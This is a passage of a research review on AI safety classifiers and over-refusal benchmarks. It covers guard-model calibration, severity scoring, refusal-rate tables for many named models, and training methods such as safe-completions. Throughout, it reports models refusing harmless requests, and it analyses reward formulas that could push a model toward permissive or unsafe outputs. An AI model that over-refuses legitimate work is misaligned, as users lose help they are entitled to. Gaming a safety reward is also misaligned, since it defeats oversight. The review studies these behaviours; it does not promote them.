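Calibration is only one of the properties a company might want. *Safety-Flag* covers ten main models, the six general-purpose models and four guard models. Each model decides whether to flag each of about 1,400 items from the same seven test sets. The study measures whether a model's errors tend to be false alarms or misses, its ECE, and how well its confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. The last measure matters for human review because a company wants to send its reviewers the items the model is most likely to get wrong.

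| General-purpose model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE | Average error with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 12.6% | 4.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 19.5% | 9.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 19.7% | 13.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 12.7% | 24.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 36.8% | 30.0% |

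The last column is the error rate on the items left to the model, averaged over every possible share of items sent to a reviewer, when the items the model is least confident about are sent first.

OLMo has nearly the best expected calibration error (ECE) in the table, but it misses more than half of the harmful content, including a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools. Llama flags 85% of the harmless content, including someone's account of coming out to their parents. Its overall ECE is 36.8%, but the figure is 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, so Llama would have appeared well calibrated on a test set of only harmful prompts.

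Human review helps some models far more than others. When reviewers took the half of the items that each model was least confident about, Gemma's error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, while OLMo's fell only from about 32% to 24.7%. Temperature scaling can't improve the choice of items for review, because it doesn't change their order. All six models had a lower ECE when they stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10 than when the probabilities behind their chosen labels were used, but those probabilities were better at picking out errors. A company might therefore prefer stated confidence for deriving thresholds from costs and label probabilities for filling a review queue.

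A rule for sending cases to review also has to work in new settings. *UniGuard* (2026) tested guard models that decide a case on their own only when their confidence is above a chosen threshold. A version without calibration training kept a high F1 score on new kinds of input only by sending many more cases to review. With that training, the threshold chosen during development worked better in the new settings.

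The four guard models in *Safety-Flag* all raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model. On data that didn't overlap with their training, they were also better calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 13% against 20.5%. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items, and ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, missed 50.2%. Many of ShieldGemma's misses reflect its narrower policy, since it covers only four kinds of harm.

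Which model is best also depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. *Safety-Flag* adds up each model's false alarms and misses, weighted by how common harmful content is and how bad a miss is. If 1% of items are harmful and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, OLMo does best of the six, with an average loss of 0.15 per item, but flagging nothing would do better, at 0.10. If a miss is a hundred times as bad, the largest Qwen model does best, with a loss of 0.27, compared with 1.00 for flagging nothing. Both calculations assume that every miss is equally bad.

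### Whether probability tracks severity

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a guard model's probabilities could be used to measure severity. Its severity scales cover 11 topics and run from level 0 (safe) to level 4. On privacy, for instance, a level 1 answer discusses a violation, level 2 gives general instructions, level 3 gives detailed instructions, and level 4 gives instructions that someone could act on directly. The levels also depend on whether an answer targets one person or a group, whether it warns the reader, and how graphic it is.

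Experts labelled 988 answers on these scales. The probability of "unsafe" from existing guard models correlated only weakly with the level experts assigned, and the models were overconfident about the milder answers. The weak correlation isn't necessarily a fault in the classifiers, since they estimate only confidence, but it becomes a problem when raising the threshold is the only way a developer can make a policy more lenient.

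### FlexBench: moving the line

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a developer does this. Its test, FlexBench, contains 2,000 prompts and 2,000 answers, each answer shown with its prompt. Annotators put every item into one of five severity tiers: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. The test uses three policies. The strict policy allows only benign items, the moderate policy also allows low-severity items, and the loose policy allows both of these and moderate-severity items.

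For a fair comparison, the team adapted each existing guard model to each policy by choosing the threshold with the best F1 score on a separate set of items. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5, they wrote each policy into the instructions instead. The table gives F1 scores on prompts. Its final row shows the score for a system that flags everything, calculated from the share of items in each tier.

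| System | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| Doubao-1.8 (ByteDance) | 78.1 | 79.9 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| BingoGuard | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| WildGuard | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| Flag everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

Qwen3Guard's F1 score falls by 16 points from the strict policy to the loose one, partly because unsafe items make up half of the test under the strict policy and only a quarter under the loose one. F1 tends to drop when the thing being detected becomes rarer. A classifier that always caught 85% of unsafe items and wrongly flagged 15% of the others would score 85 under the strict policy and 74 under the loose one. The other 5 points or so of Qwen3Guard's fall are better evidence that a safe-or-unsafe score can't serve several policies.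 Llama Guard 3 performs worst, and its tuned thresholds do no better than flagging everything under the strict and moderate policies.

### How FlexGuard learns severity

FlexGuard is the team's own guard model. It gives each item a category and a score from 0 to 100, with 20 points for each severity tier, so a developer can set the threshold at 20 for the strict policy, 40 for the moderate one or 60 for the loose one. A developer with labelled examples can instead search for the threshold with the best F1 score. The FlexGuard results in the table were obtained this way. With the preset thresholds, it scored 80.6, 83.6 and 76.6, still higher than every other model under the moderate and loose policies.

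Public training data rarely includes severity, so the team had a larger language model, Doubao-1.6-Pro, score each item according to written rules. Its scores sometimes conflicted with the original labels, so the team rescaled them to 0–40 for items labelled safe and 40–100 for items labelled unsafe. A raw score of 70 becomes 28 for a safe item and 82 for an unsafe one. Ding and colleagues call this step calibration, but it doesn't match probabilities to frequencies, so a FlexGuard score of 70 doesn't mean that 70% of such items are violations.

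An 8-billion-parameter model then learned to imitate the larger model's explanations and scores. A further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs, gave it up to 3 points per item:

$$R = \pm 1 + \left(2 - \frac{4\,|\hat{r} - r|}{E_{\max}}\right)$$

The first term is +1 for the right category and −1 for the wrong one. In the second term, $r$ is the target score, $\hat{r}$ is the model's score and $E_{\max}$ is the largest possible error for that target. If the target is 82 and the model gives the right category and a score of 70, the reward is about 2.4.

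This formula has a drawback for ambiguous requests. It penalises the absolute size of the error, so when the right score is uncertain, the model's best answer is the median of the plausible scores. Suppose six in ten requests with a certain wording deserve a 10 and the rest deserve a 90. The average is 42, but the model gets the highest average reward by answering 10, which would let all of them through even under the strict policy. A question that is probably about a school laboratory but possibly about a weapon could be treated this way. FlexGuard scores severity, which other guard models leave out, but a developer still needs a separate estimate of confidence.

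### A continuous score is not enough

FlexGuard differs from the other guard models in several ways, so the team trained simpler versions to find out which differences mattered. For one version, they converted safe-or-unsafe labels into random scores that averaged 20 for safe items and 80 for unsafe ones. This version could produce scores along the whole scale, but its training data contained no information about which unsafe items were worse.

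| Training method | Average F1 on prompts | F1 under the worst policy |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe labels | 64.3 | 59.5 |
| Random scores based on those labels | 64.6 | 51.9 |
| Scores based on severity rules, adjusted to the labels | 77.9 | 72.3 |
| Full FlexGuard | 81.8 | 78.3 |

On prompts, the random scores barely changed the average but lowered the worst result by 7.6 points. On answers, they also lowered the average, from 64.6 to 58.5. Scores that contained information about severity raised the average on prompts by more than 13 points. When the team kept the reinforcement learning but rewarded only the category, the average fell to 69.7, so reinforcement learning helped only when the reward included severity. A product that replaces "unsafe" with a number from 0 to 100 may therefore offer nothing new unless the people who trained it had information about severity to use.

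FlexGuard's lead may be somewhat inflated. A language model drafted the severity labels in FlexBench before annotators corrected them. Ding and colleagues report exactly the same agreement with humans for that model as for Doubao-1.6-Pro, which suggests that one model both drafted the test's labels and scored FlexGuard's training data. If so, any of the model's quirks that the annotators left in the labels would favour FlexGuard. Training on the larger model's scores may also have made FlexGuard better at recognising harmful text in general, apart from judging its severity.

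FlexGuard's advantage is smaller or absent on other tests. Its worst result on answers in FlexBench was 75.8, against 74.8 for BingoGuard. On older sets of prompts labelled only safe or unsafe, it averaged 84.0, slightly below BingoGuard's 84.4.

### Disagreement over severity

Severity labels are uncertain. Doubao-1.6-Pro chose the same tier as human annotators for 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of answers, and GPT-5 did so a little over half the time. Doubao was more reliable at ranking items by severity than at choosing the exact tier. The rank correlation between its scores and the human tiers was 0.83 for prompts and 0.81 for answers, where 1 would mean an identical order. A severity score may therefore be good enough to decide which flagged requests a reviewer should see first, but less trustworthy when a single tier separates a full answer from a refusal.

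Researchers also define severity differently. *MME-Safety* (2026), a test for models that handle images, uses a scale from 0 to 10 on which minor, reversible harm scores 1 to 3, irreversible but non-lethal harm scores 4 to 6, and lethal or catastrophic harm scores 7 or more. It rates the intention behind a request, while BingoGuard's scales rate the content of an answer. A vague overview of bomb-making would probably score 7 or more on *MME-Safety*'s scale, because the intended result is lethal, and land in the middle of BingoGuard's. A developer who copied a threshold from one scale to the other would therefore get a very different policy.

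### Prompts and answers need separate tests

The gap between intention and content also appears when researchers rate both sides of a conversation. In the Microsoft study of paired prompts and answers, the drop in severity from prompt to answer varied by subject. About 25% of prompts with sexual content got an answer that was also harmful in that category, compared with 7% to 11% for hate, violence and self-harm.

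Hu and colleagues also asked language models to grade the text, and the models did much worse on answers than on prompts. GPT-5 identified 92% of the harmful labels on prompts and 48% of those on answers. When it called a prompt harmful, it was right 82% of the time. When it called an answer harmful, it was right 23% of the time. Harmful answers were rare in this sample, which explains some of the false alarms but not the misses. Many of the errors involved educational explanations or alarming words in an otherwise safe answer. A partial answer on a dangerous subject is likely to contain both, so an automatic grader may be least reliable on the responses that a graded system would produce.

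The prompt can also affect how a guard model classifies the answer. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompts, the share of answers classified as unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard. The change was less than one point for ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and answers. A company that trains its main model to give careful partial answers could find that a guard model like Qwen3Guard or WildGuard blocks many of them because of the prompt.

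### Severity depends on who is asking

Scoring text alone also means assuming an average reader. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in the two fields wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability, taking account of debts, illness and isolation. OpenAI's o3 model rated the safety of the same advice from 1 to 7, with and without the user's profile.

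Without a profile, the advice scored about 5, or "safe". For users with low vulnerability it scored 5 to 6, and for highly vulnerable users it scored 3, or "somewhat unsafe". These scores concern harm to the person asking, not misuse against someone else, but a guard model that reads only the text can't adjust for the user in either case. Adding up to five facts about the user's circumstances to the prompt did not close the gap, whether they were the facts people said they would be most likely to mention or the ones professionals considered most important.

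Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against those of doctors or financial advisers, so the two-point drop is only a rough estimate. The existence of a drop is more convincing than its size, because the ratings for highly vulnerable users fell for all three models and on both subjects.

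## Tests of how often models refuse harmless requests

A main model can refuse a harmless request even when no guard model has flagged it, so researchers also send harmless requests to whole systems and count the refusals.

An over-refusal benchmark combines harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, harmful prompts for comparison, and a judge that labels each answer. Without the harmful prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless prompts, including figures of speech and questions about video games, and made 200 harmful counterparts by changing as few words as possible. For example, they paired a question about killing a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, with a question about killing a person. Three of the researchers labelled the answers as full compliance, full refusal or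 partial refusal.

With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partially refused another 22%. For example, it wouldn't explain how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14%. Meta dropped the prompt after this and other criticism. A model from Mistral fully refused less than 1%, but it also complied with the most dangerous prompts. Röttger and colleagues concluded that over-refusing models were reacting to particular words and phrases.

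### OR-Bench and the trade-off with safety

XSTest soon became too easy for newer models, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the creation of test prompts in *OR-Bench*. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful prompts, then rewrote each one as five prompts that were meant to look harmful but be harmless. The team kept the 80,000 rewritten prompts that a majority of three other models judged safe. About 1,000 of these, which several leading models had refused, form a harder subset. The benchmark also includes 600 harmful prompts.

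Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89). Lowering a classifier's threshold likewise blocks more harmful requests and more harmless ones. A model that was better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart could refuse more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones, so the correlation doesn't prove that safety requires over-refusal.

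The correlation also seems to depend on the prompts. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on instructions for a robot that looks after patients and found almost no correlation (−0.099) between carrying out harmful instructions and refusing harmless ones. One possible reason for the difference is that OR-Bench's hard subset contains only prompts that had already provoked refusals.

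How researchers select prompts affects the refusal rate. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) compared a pool of prompts made by OR-Bench's method with prompts chosen because they lay near the boundary between what models answer and what they refuse. The average refusal rate was much higher on the boundary prompts. A benchmark refusal rate of 30% therefore means that a model refused 30% of a deliberately difficult set of prompts.

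### Results for newer models

In August 2026, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks to six models, to find refused prompts for a secondary experiment in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. An answer counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both classified it as one. The table shows refusals on XSTest, OR-Bench's hard subset, FalseReject (a 2025 set of harmless prompts that seem toxic) and HarmBench, whose prompts are harmful.

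| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard | FalseReject | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, written refusals only | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Opus 5, with classifier blocks | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 94.3% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
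| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

XSTest no longer distinguishes between these models, but the newer sets still do. Haiku 4.5 refused the most on both of the harder harmless sets and on the harmful requests in HarmBench, which fits the pattern reported in OR-Bench.

Opus 5 has two rows because Anthropic's classifiers stopped many prompts before or during the answer. The other models had far fewer blocks, and the table omits those blocks. On OR-Bench's hard subset, classifier blocks account for 74% of Opus 5's refusals, so a developer who saw only the 23.6% refusal rate might put too much blame on the model's training.

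Over-refusal may be worse with inputs other than text. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test for models that take audio input, reports an average over-refusal rate of 66.2% for Gemini 2.5, the highest of the models it covers.

### Biology

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) built *RefusalBench* from 141 prompts about designing proteins, in 47 groups of three that share a task but differ in target. In one group, each prompt asks for a protein that binds tightly to a different target: a human receptor, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin that the US government controls as a dangerous agent. The researchers call these levels benign, borderline and dual-use. They sent each prompt five times to each of 19 models.

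| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Clearly harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |

Kimi refused nearly every prompt, while Grok refused few benign prompts and most dual-use ones. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign prompts as Opus 4.6, with no gain on dual-use prompts because Opus 4.6 already refused all of them.

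It isn't clear that a model should refuse the dual-use prompts, though, because they describe legitimate research. The team therefore also wrote the 15 clearly harmful prompts in the last column, which ask for help making something more dangerous and mention no defensive or medical purpose. The choice of harmful prompts can matter as much as the choice of harmless ones. Gemini looks poor at telling safe from dangerous when the comparison uses the dual-use prompts (17.0% against 3.8%), but excellent when it uses the clearly harmful ones (96.0% against 3.8%).

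### Health, and who decides what is harmless

*Health-ORSC-Bench*, by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), contains 31,920 prompts on subjects such as drug abuse, self-harm and medical misinformation. The team collected 2,306 harmful health prompts and had a language model rewrite them as harmless ones. They kept a rewritten prompt if at least four of seven guard models classified it as harmless.

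They then tested 30 models. On the hardest 1,000 prompts, GPT-5 refused 66.8%, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 50.1%, Gemini 3 Pro refused 46.9% and Qwen-Max refused 0.1%. The selection inflates these figures, because a prompt entered the hardest set only if at least 10 of 30 models had refused it in a preliminary run. If those were the same 30 models, as they appear to be, the average refusal rate, which was 42%, could not have been below 33%.

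Some of the prompts may not be harmless. One asks for "a scheme for reframing dermoscopy hues so they buttress an illusory melanocytic story". Dermoscopy is the magnified examination of skin, so this looks like a request to make images support a false story about a mole. Fifteen models refused it, and the benchmark counts each refusal as a mistake. The seven guard models that approved the prompts include Llama Guard 3, which missed about a third of the harmful items in *Safety-Flag*. When a guard model misses a harmful prompt, a main model that correctly refuses it gets a worse score.

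### What a binary judge hides

A judge with only two labels has to count a partial answer as either compliance or refusal. Suppose three models each get 100 harmless prompts. The last column uses the losses from the earlier worked example, which are 10 for refusing a harmless request and 2 for partially answering it.

| Model | Full answers | Partial answers | Refusals | Refusal rate if partial answers count as compliance | Refusal rate if they count as refusal | Total loss |
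|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 20 | 20% | 20% | 200 |
| B | 20 | 60 | 20 | 20% | 80% | 320 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 80 | 80% | 80% | 800 |

If a test counts partial answers as compliance, models A and B have the same refusal rate, although B's users lose 60% more than A's. If it counts them as refusals, B and C have the same rate, although C's users lose two and a half times as much as B's.

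RefusalBench's judges choose from five labels, and its results include a real example of two models that refuse at similar rates but answer differently. On the dual-use prompts, MiniMax M2.7 refused 14.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17.0%. But MiniMax fully answered 64.7% of the prompts and partially answered 19.1%, while Gemini fully answered 16.2% and partially answered 64.3%. The refusal rates include indirect refusals, in which the model deflects or answers a different question. If only direct refusals count, the order reverses, with 14.0% for MiniMax and 6.4% for Gemini. If direct refusals, indirect refusals and partial answers all count, the rates are 33.1% and 81.3%.

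Whether Gemini's behaviour is better depends on what it left out. A biologist with a legitimate project would usually prefer MiniMax, but a safety team might prefer Gemini if it left out the dangerous parts. The labels don't show which behaviour is better. Weidener and colleagues examined 540 partial answers to dual-use prompts from the nine models that often gave such answers, and only 32% cited a safety concern. The rest may have been incomplete for reasons unrelated to safety.

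Studies also use "partial" to mean different things. In XSTest, a partial refusal can be a lecture followed by a complete answer, which delays the user by a few seconds. Llama 2, for example, declined to promote harmful activities and then listed ways to kill time at an airport. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reuses the judge instructions from OR-Bench, which have no label for partial answers. The labels are direct answer, direct refusal and indirect refusal, and the study counts both kinds of refusal together.

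Many benchmarks detect refusals by searching answers for phrases such as "I can't help" instead of using a judge model. Jordan found that this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8% across all the prompts, compared with 20.9% from the judge models, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal and then answers. For Opus 5, which words its refusals more conversationally, the phrase search found 7.0% and the judges found 11.5%. Health-ORSC-Bench also counts refusals by keyword, so its figures may contain similar errors. A language model graded helpfulness separately, and GPT-5 scored well despite its high refusal rate, so some of its "refusals" probably contained useful answers.

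*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) gives a judge model a more detailed, five-point scale, from a direct answer to a response that scolds the user or ends the conversation. But one grade covers both an answer that omits key details and a refusal that offers a useful alternative.

### How models refuse

Two refusals can also differ in what they say to the user. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, developed a classification from pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. It has three layers:

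- **Action:** whether the model complied fully, partially or not at all. What it did counts, even if it announced something else.
- **Reason:** whether a refusal cited ethics, the provider's policy or the model's own inability, or gave no reason.
- **Wording:** whether the refusal was explicit, and whether it came with additions such as an apology, sympathy, criticism of the request or an alternative.

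In August 2026 the team published results for 16 models on 200 harmful prompts, about a third of which came from real conversations. Two researchers coded 100 of the 3,200 answers and agreed on every label in the first two layers. GPT-5.5 then coded the full set.

The models didn't comply in 77% of cases, complied fully in 17% and partially in 4%, and safety filters blocked most of the rest. A refusal rate wouldn't include the reasons given for refusing, which the second layer records. Of the refusals, 70% cited ethics and 23% gave no reason. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 cited ethics in 92% of its own. Apologies fell from over 90% of refusals in OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 to 4% or less by early 2026. When prompts concerned suicide or self-harm, about 40% of refusals described the request as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends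 a nonjudgmental attitude.

The third layer matters most for graded responses. In 39% of refusals, the model went on to give other useful information or content, and a binary judge would count these the same as hard refusals. This figure is approximate because GPT-5.5 matched the human coders on this label only 83% of the time. The prompts were harmful, so most of these refusals were presumably correct. The study didn't test how people react to the different styles.

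### Blind refusal

The benchmarks so far count refusing a harmless request as a mistake. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) studies requests for help breaking a rule, where refusing may be a mistake because the rule is bad. Each of its 1,290 invented cases describes someone who wants to get round a rule set by an authority such as an employer, a landlord or a government. In the control cases, the rule is fair. In the others, the authority has no right to impose the rule, its content is indefensible, someone is applying it unfairly, or the person has a compelling reason for an exception. Automated checks removed cases in which a reasonable person might defend the rule.

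Across 18 model configurations, the models refused 75.4% of requests to evade bad rules. The GPT-5.4 models helped least often, with about 8% to 11% of these requests. Grok 4 helped with 58.0%, but it also helped with 33.5% of requests to evade fair rules, so much of the difference comes from it being more permissive in general. The models discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed in 57.5% of the bad-rule cases, but usually still refused. Human reviewers thought the judge model gave too much credit for this discussion.

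Calling these refusals "blind" is a little too strong, because the models were about six times as likely to help when the rule was bad (24.6% of requests) as when it was fair (4.2%). The 75.4% refusal rate for bad rules also includes every answer that left the user unable to do what they had asked, so a tenant who wanted to evade an unfair rule and got a detailed explanation of how to challenge it would count as refused.

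Caution is defensible here because a model has only the user's account. The test cases include enough facts to show that the rule is bad, but a real user can leave out any facts that justify it. Some of the help could also be dangerous in itself. An automated check found that 57% of the bad-rule cases called for risky knowledge, such as how to defeat a security system. But the models still declined 59.6% of the remaining cases, so that danger explains only part of the refusals. Pattison and colleagues worry that advice on coping with unjust rules will become harder to find as people move from public forums to chatbots.

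### How common these refusals are, and what they cost

None of these benchmarks can measure how often ordinary users are refused. Cui and colleagues note that randomly chosen natural prompts produce very few refusals. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) used 610 mental health test conversations that were not designed to provoke refusals, though they were not a sample of real traffic either. Opus 5 refused 1.6% of them, and Fable 5, whose classifiers pass some flagged requests to a weaker model, refused 0.5%. The other models refused none. In medicine, researchers have reported refusal rates almost entirely for exam-style questions, according to *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*.

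Suppose one in 1,000 requests to a chatbot resembles OR-Bench's hard prompts, and the model refuses 10% of those and no other harmless requests. It then wrongly refuses one request in 10,000 overall, but one in 20 from a toxicologist half of whose questions resemble those prompts. The benchmark score is the same in both cases, and only data about real users could show how many people are in the toxicologist's position.

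The tests also give every refusal the same weight, but the decision rule depends on how much harm each one causes. A programmer who can't get help stopping a Python process will rephrase the question or search the web. In an automated protein-design system, one refusal can halt every later step. Opus 5's refusals in *HealthBench-Psych* were concentrated on questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about patient care, where a delay could matter.

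Repeating a refused request in the same words rarely helps. Jordan repeated each refused harmless prompt four times, and the share that got a mixture of answers and refusals ranged from about 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 15% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though these figures depend heavily on how disputed answers are counted. Asking for an explanation instead of something usable, such as instructions or code, works much better. Jordan took 265 requests for usable material that a model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models then consistently answered 263 of them. In most of these cases, a model that refused could apparently have offered a general explanation instead.

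## Training experiments that compare refusals with partial answers

A model that refuses to write instructions will often explain the same topic, so a developer could try training it to offer the explanation instead of refusing. OpenAI tested this in 2025 by training two otherwise similar models, one to refuse and one to help as far as its policy allowed. In earlier work, the company had given models a second kind of refusal but no partial answers.

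### Rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) sorts ideal responses into three types. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't comply. A soft refusal is more tailored. If someone asks about methods of self-harm, the model acknowledges their distress but still declines. Compliance is the ideal response to all other requests, including borderline ones such as classifying a hateful text. A soft refusal withholds everything the user asked for, so it is a refusal with an explanation rather than a partial answer.

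The OpenAI team wanted to rely less on human feedback because people who rank answers follow their own habits when the instructions are vague. Some annotators, for example, preferred replies with a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. The new method breaks the policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the training process adds a weighted sum of these estimates to the usual reward for helpfulness. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has used such rewards since GPT-4.

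Researchers on the team compared three models on 353 prompts without knowing which model had written which answer:

| Safety training | Answers with no disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human feedback | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score here combines the other two columns and treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. The percentages imply that the rule-based model gave about 10 unsafe answers and wrongly refused about 8 requests, while the human-feedback model gave no unsafe answers and wrongly refused about 43. The rule-based model is better only if an unsafe answer is less than about three and a half times as bad as a wrong refusal. The losses of 100 and 10 in the earlier worked example make an unsafe answer ten times as bad, so the human-feedback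 model is clearly better under those losses.

Mu and colleagues also shifted the balance between safety and over-refusal by changing the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer in the training data. Raising the share it should refuse made the model safer but also more prone to over-refusal.

### Three modes in supervised training

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. The method starts with supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples. To make the examples, the team gives a model a prompt with the relevant safety policy and tells it to consult the policy before answering. A second model discards any unsafe answers. The team then trains the new model on the remaining reasoning and answers but leaves the policy out of the prompts, so the new model has to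 learn to recall it.

The examples teach the model to choose one of three modes:

- **Direct answer:** the model answers in full because the request is harmless.
- **Partial answer:** the model gives general guidance without operational detail, because the policy restricts the content but doesn't ban it. OpenAI calls this mode "safe-completion" too.
- **Refusal with redirection:** the model declines, briefly says why and suggests an alternative.

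In one example of redirection, a user asks whether they could pay for some gum and walk out of a shop with earbuds in their bag. The model declines to advise on stealing, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on crime. Under the old version, a model refused any prompt that asked for advice on wrongdoing, or came too close to asking. Under the new one, it decides based on whether its answer would make a harmful act materially easier. Someone who asks what strategies car thieves use can get a broad overview of well-known methods. But if a user makes a harmful intention clear, for example by saying they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even to give information general enough for the policy to otherwise allow.

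### The reward

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and two other models score them. One score, *s*, measures safety from 0 to 1, with 0 for severe or definite violations and intermediate values for mild or borderline ones. The other, *h*, measures helpfulness from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s$$

Here are some illustrative values for an ambiguous question, such as the one about what to mix into a drink:

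| Response | Helpfulness (*h*) | Safety (*s*) | Reward (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full but unsafe answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Hard refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Partial answer | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

The partial answer earns a much higher reward. If the question were plainly harmless, a full answer would also have a safety score of 1.0 and would earn a reward of 1.0, so the formula discourages unnecessary partial answers. A refusal can also earn a good reward, because clear reasons and useful alternatives raise its helpfulness score. A well-explained refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.5 would earn 0.50, slightly less than the partial answer.

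The formula is a crude guide to the worst harms, though. In the table, the unsafe answer gets twice the reward of the hard refusal. A severe violation would get 0, only 0.10 less than the hard refusal, however many people the answer might kill. In decision theory, a developer can weight one mistake a thousand times as heavily as another, which a reward between 0 and 1 doesn't allow.

This matters when the model can't predict how the safety scorer will judge an answer. Suppose a full answer has a 60% chance of scoring 1.0 for safety and a 40% chance of scoring 0. Its average reward is 0.60, slightly more than the partial answer's 0.57, so training would favour the full answer even though it is a severe violation 40% of the time. OpenAI could prevent this with a stricter safety scorer, and nothing in the published results suggests that GPT-5 produces such answers for this reason. But the safety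 comes mostly from the scorer, and multiplying the two scores adds little.

The formula also has no term for the probability that a user means harm. Policy writers have to decide in advance how much detail is too much, considering everyone who might send the same message.

### One question in two wordings

OpenAI's main illustration is a question about setting off fireworks from a distance. One version reads like an engineering exercise, and OpenAI's o3 model, which had been trained to refuse, answered it in full with specific values and components. The other version asks for the same information but begins "Tell me how to". o3 treated that request as one about explosives and refused in one sentence. The answer would have been equally dangerous in both cases, but o3's response depended on the apparent intention. *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, OpenAI's summary for general readers,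 lists a Fourth of July display and a school project as possible harmless purposes.

GPT-5 declined to give the specifics when asked the engineering version. It referred the user to safety standards, the manufacturer's data and a licensed professional, and offered to draft either a checklist of questions for the supplier or a circuit model without numbers.

The example illustrates the problem well but is weaker evidence for the solution. Yuan and colleagues show GPT-5's answer to only one of the two wordings, so we can't tell whether GPT-5 treats them alike. A professional preparing a legal display would also have found o3's full answer more useful.

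Studies would also differ in how they classify GPT-5's answer. It opens with an apology, so a keyword search would probably label it a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how training examples affect over-refusal, counts an answer as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core information, as GPT-5's does. The answer would probably score 3 on OpenAI's 1-to-4 helpfulness scale because it offers concrete alternatives.

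### The two comparisons

For a controlled test, the team trained two models with the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and the same non-safety data. One learned to refuse, and the other received safe-completion training. The team also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking (the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers).

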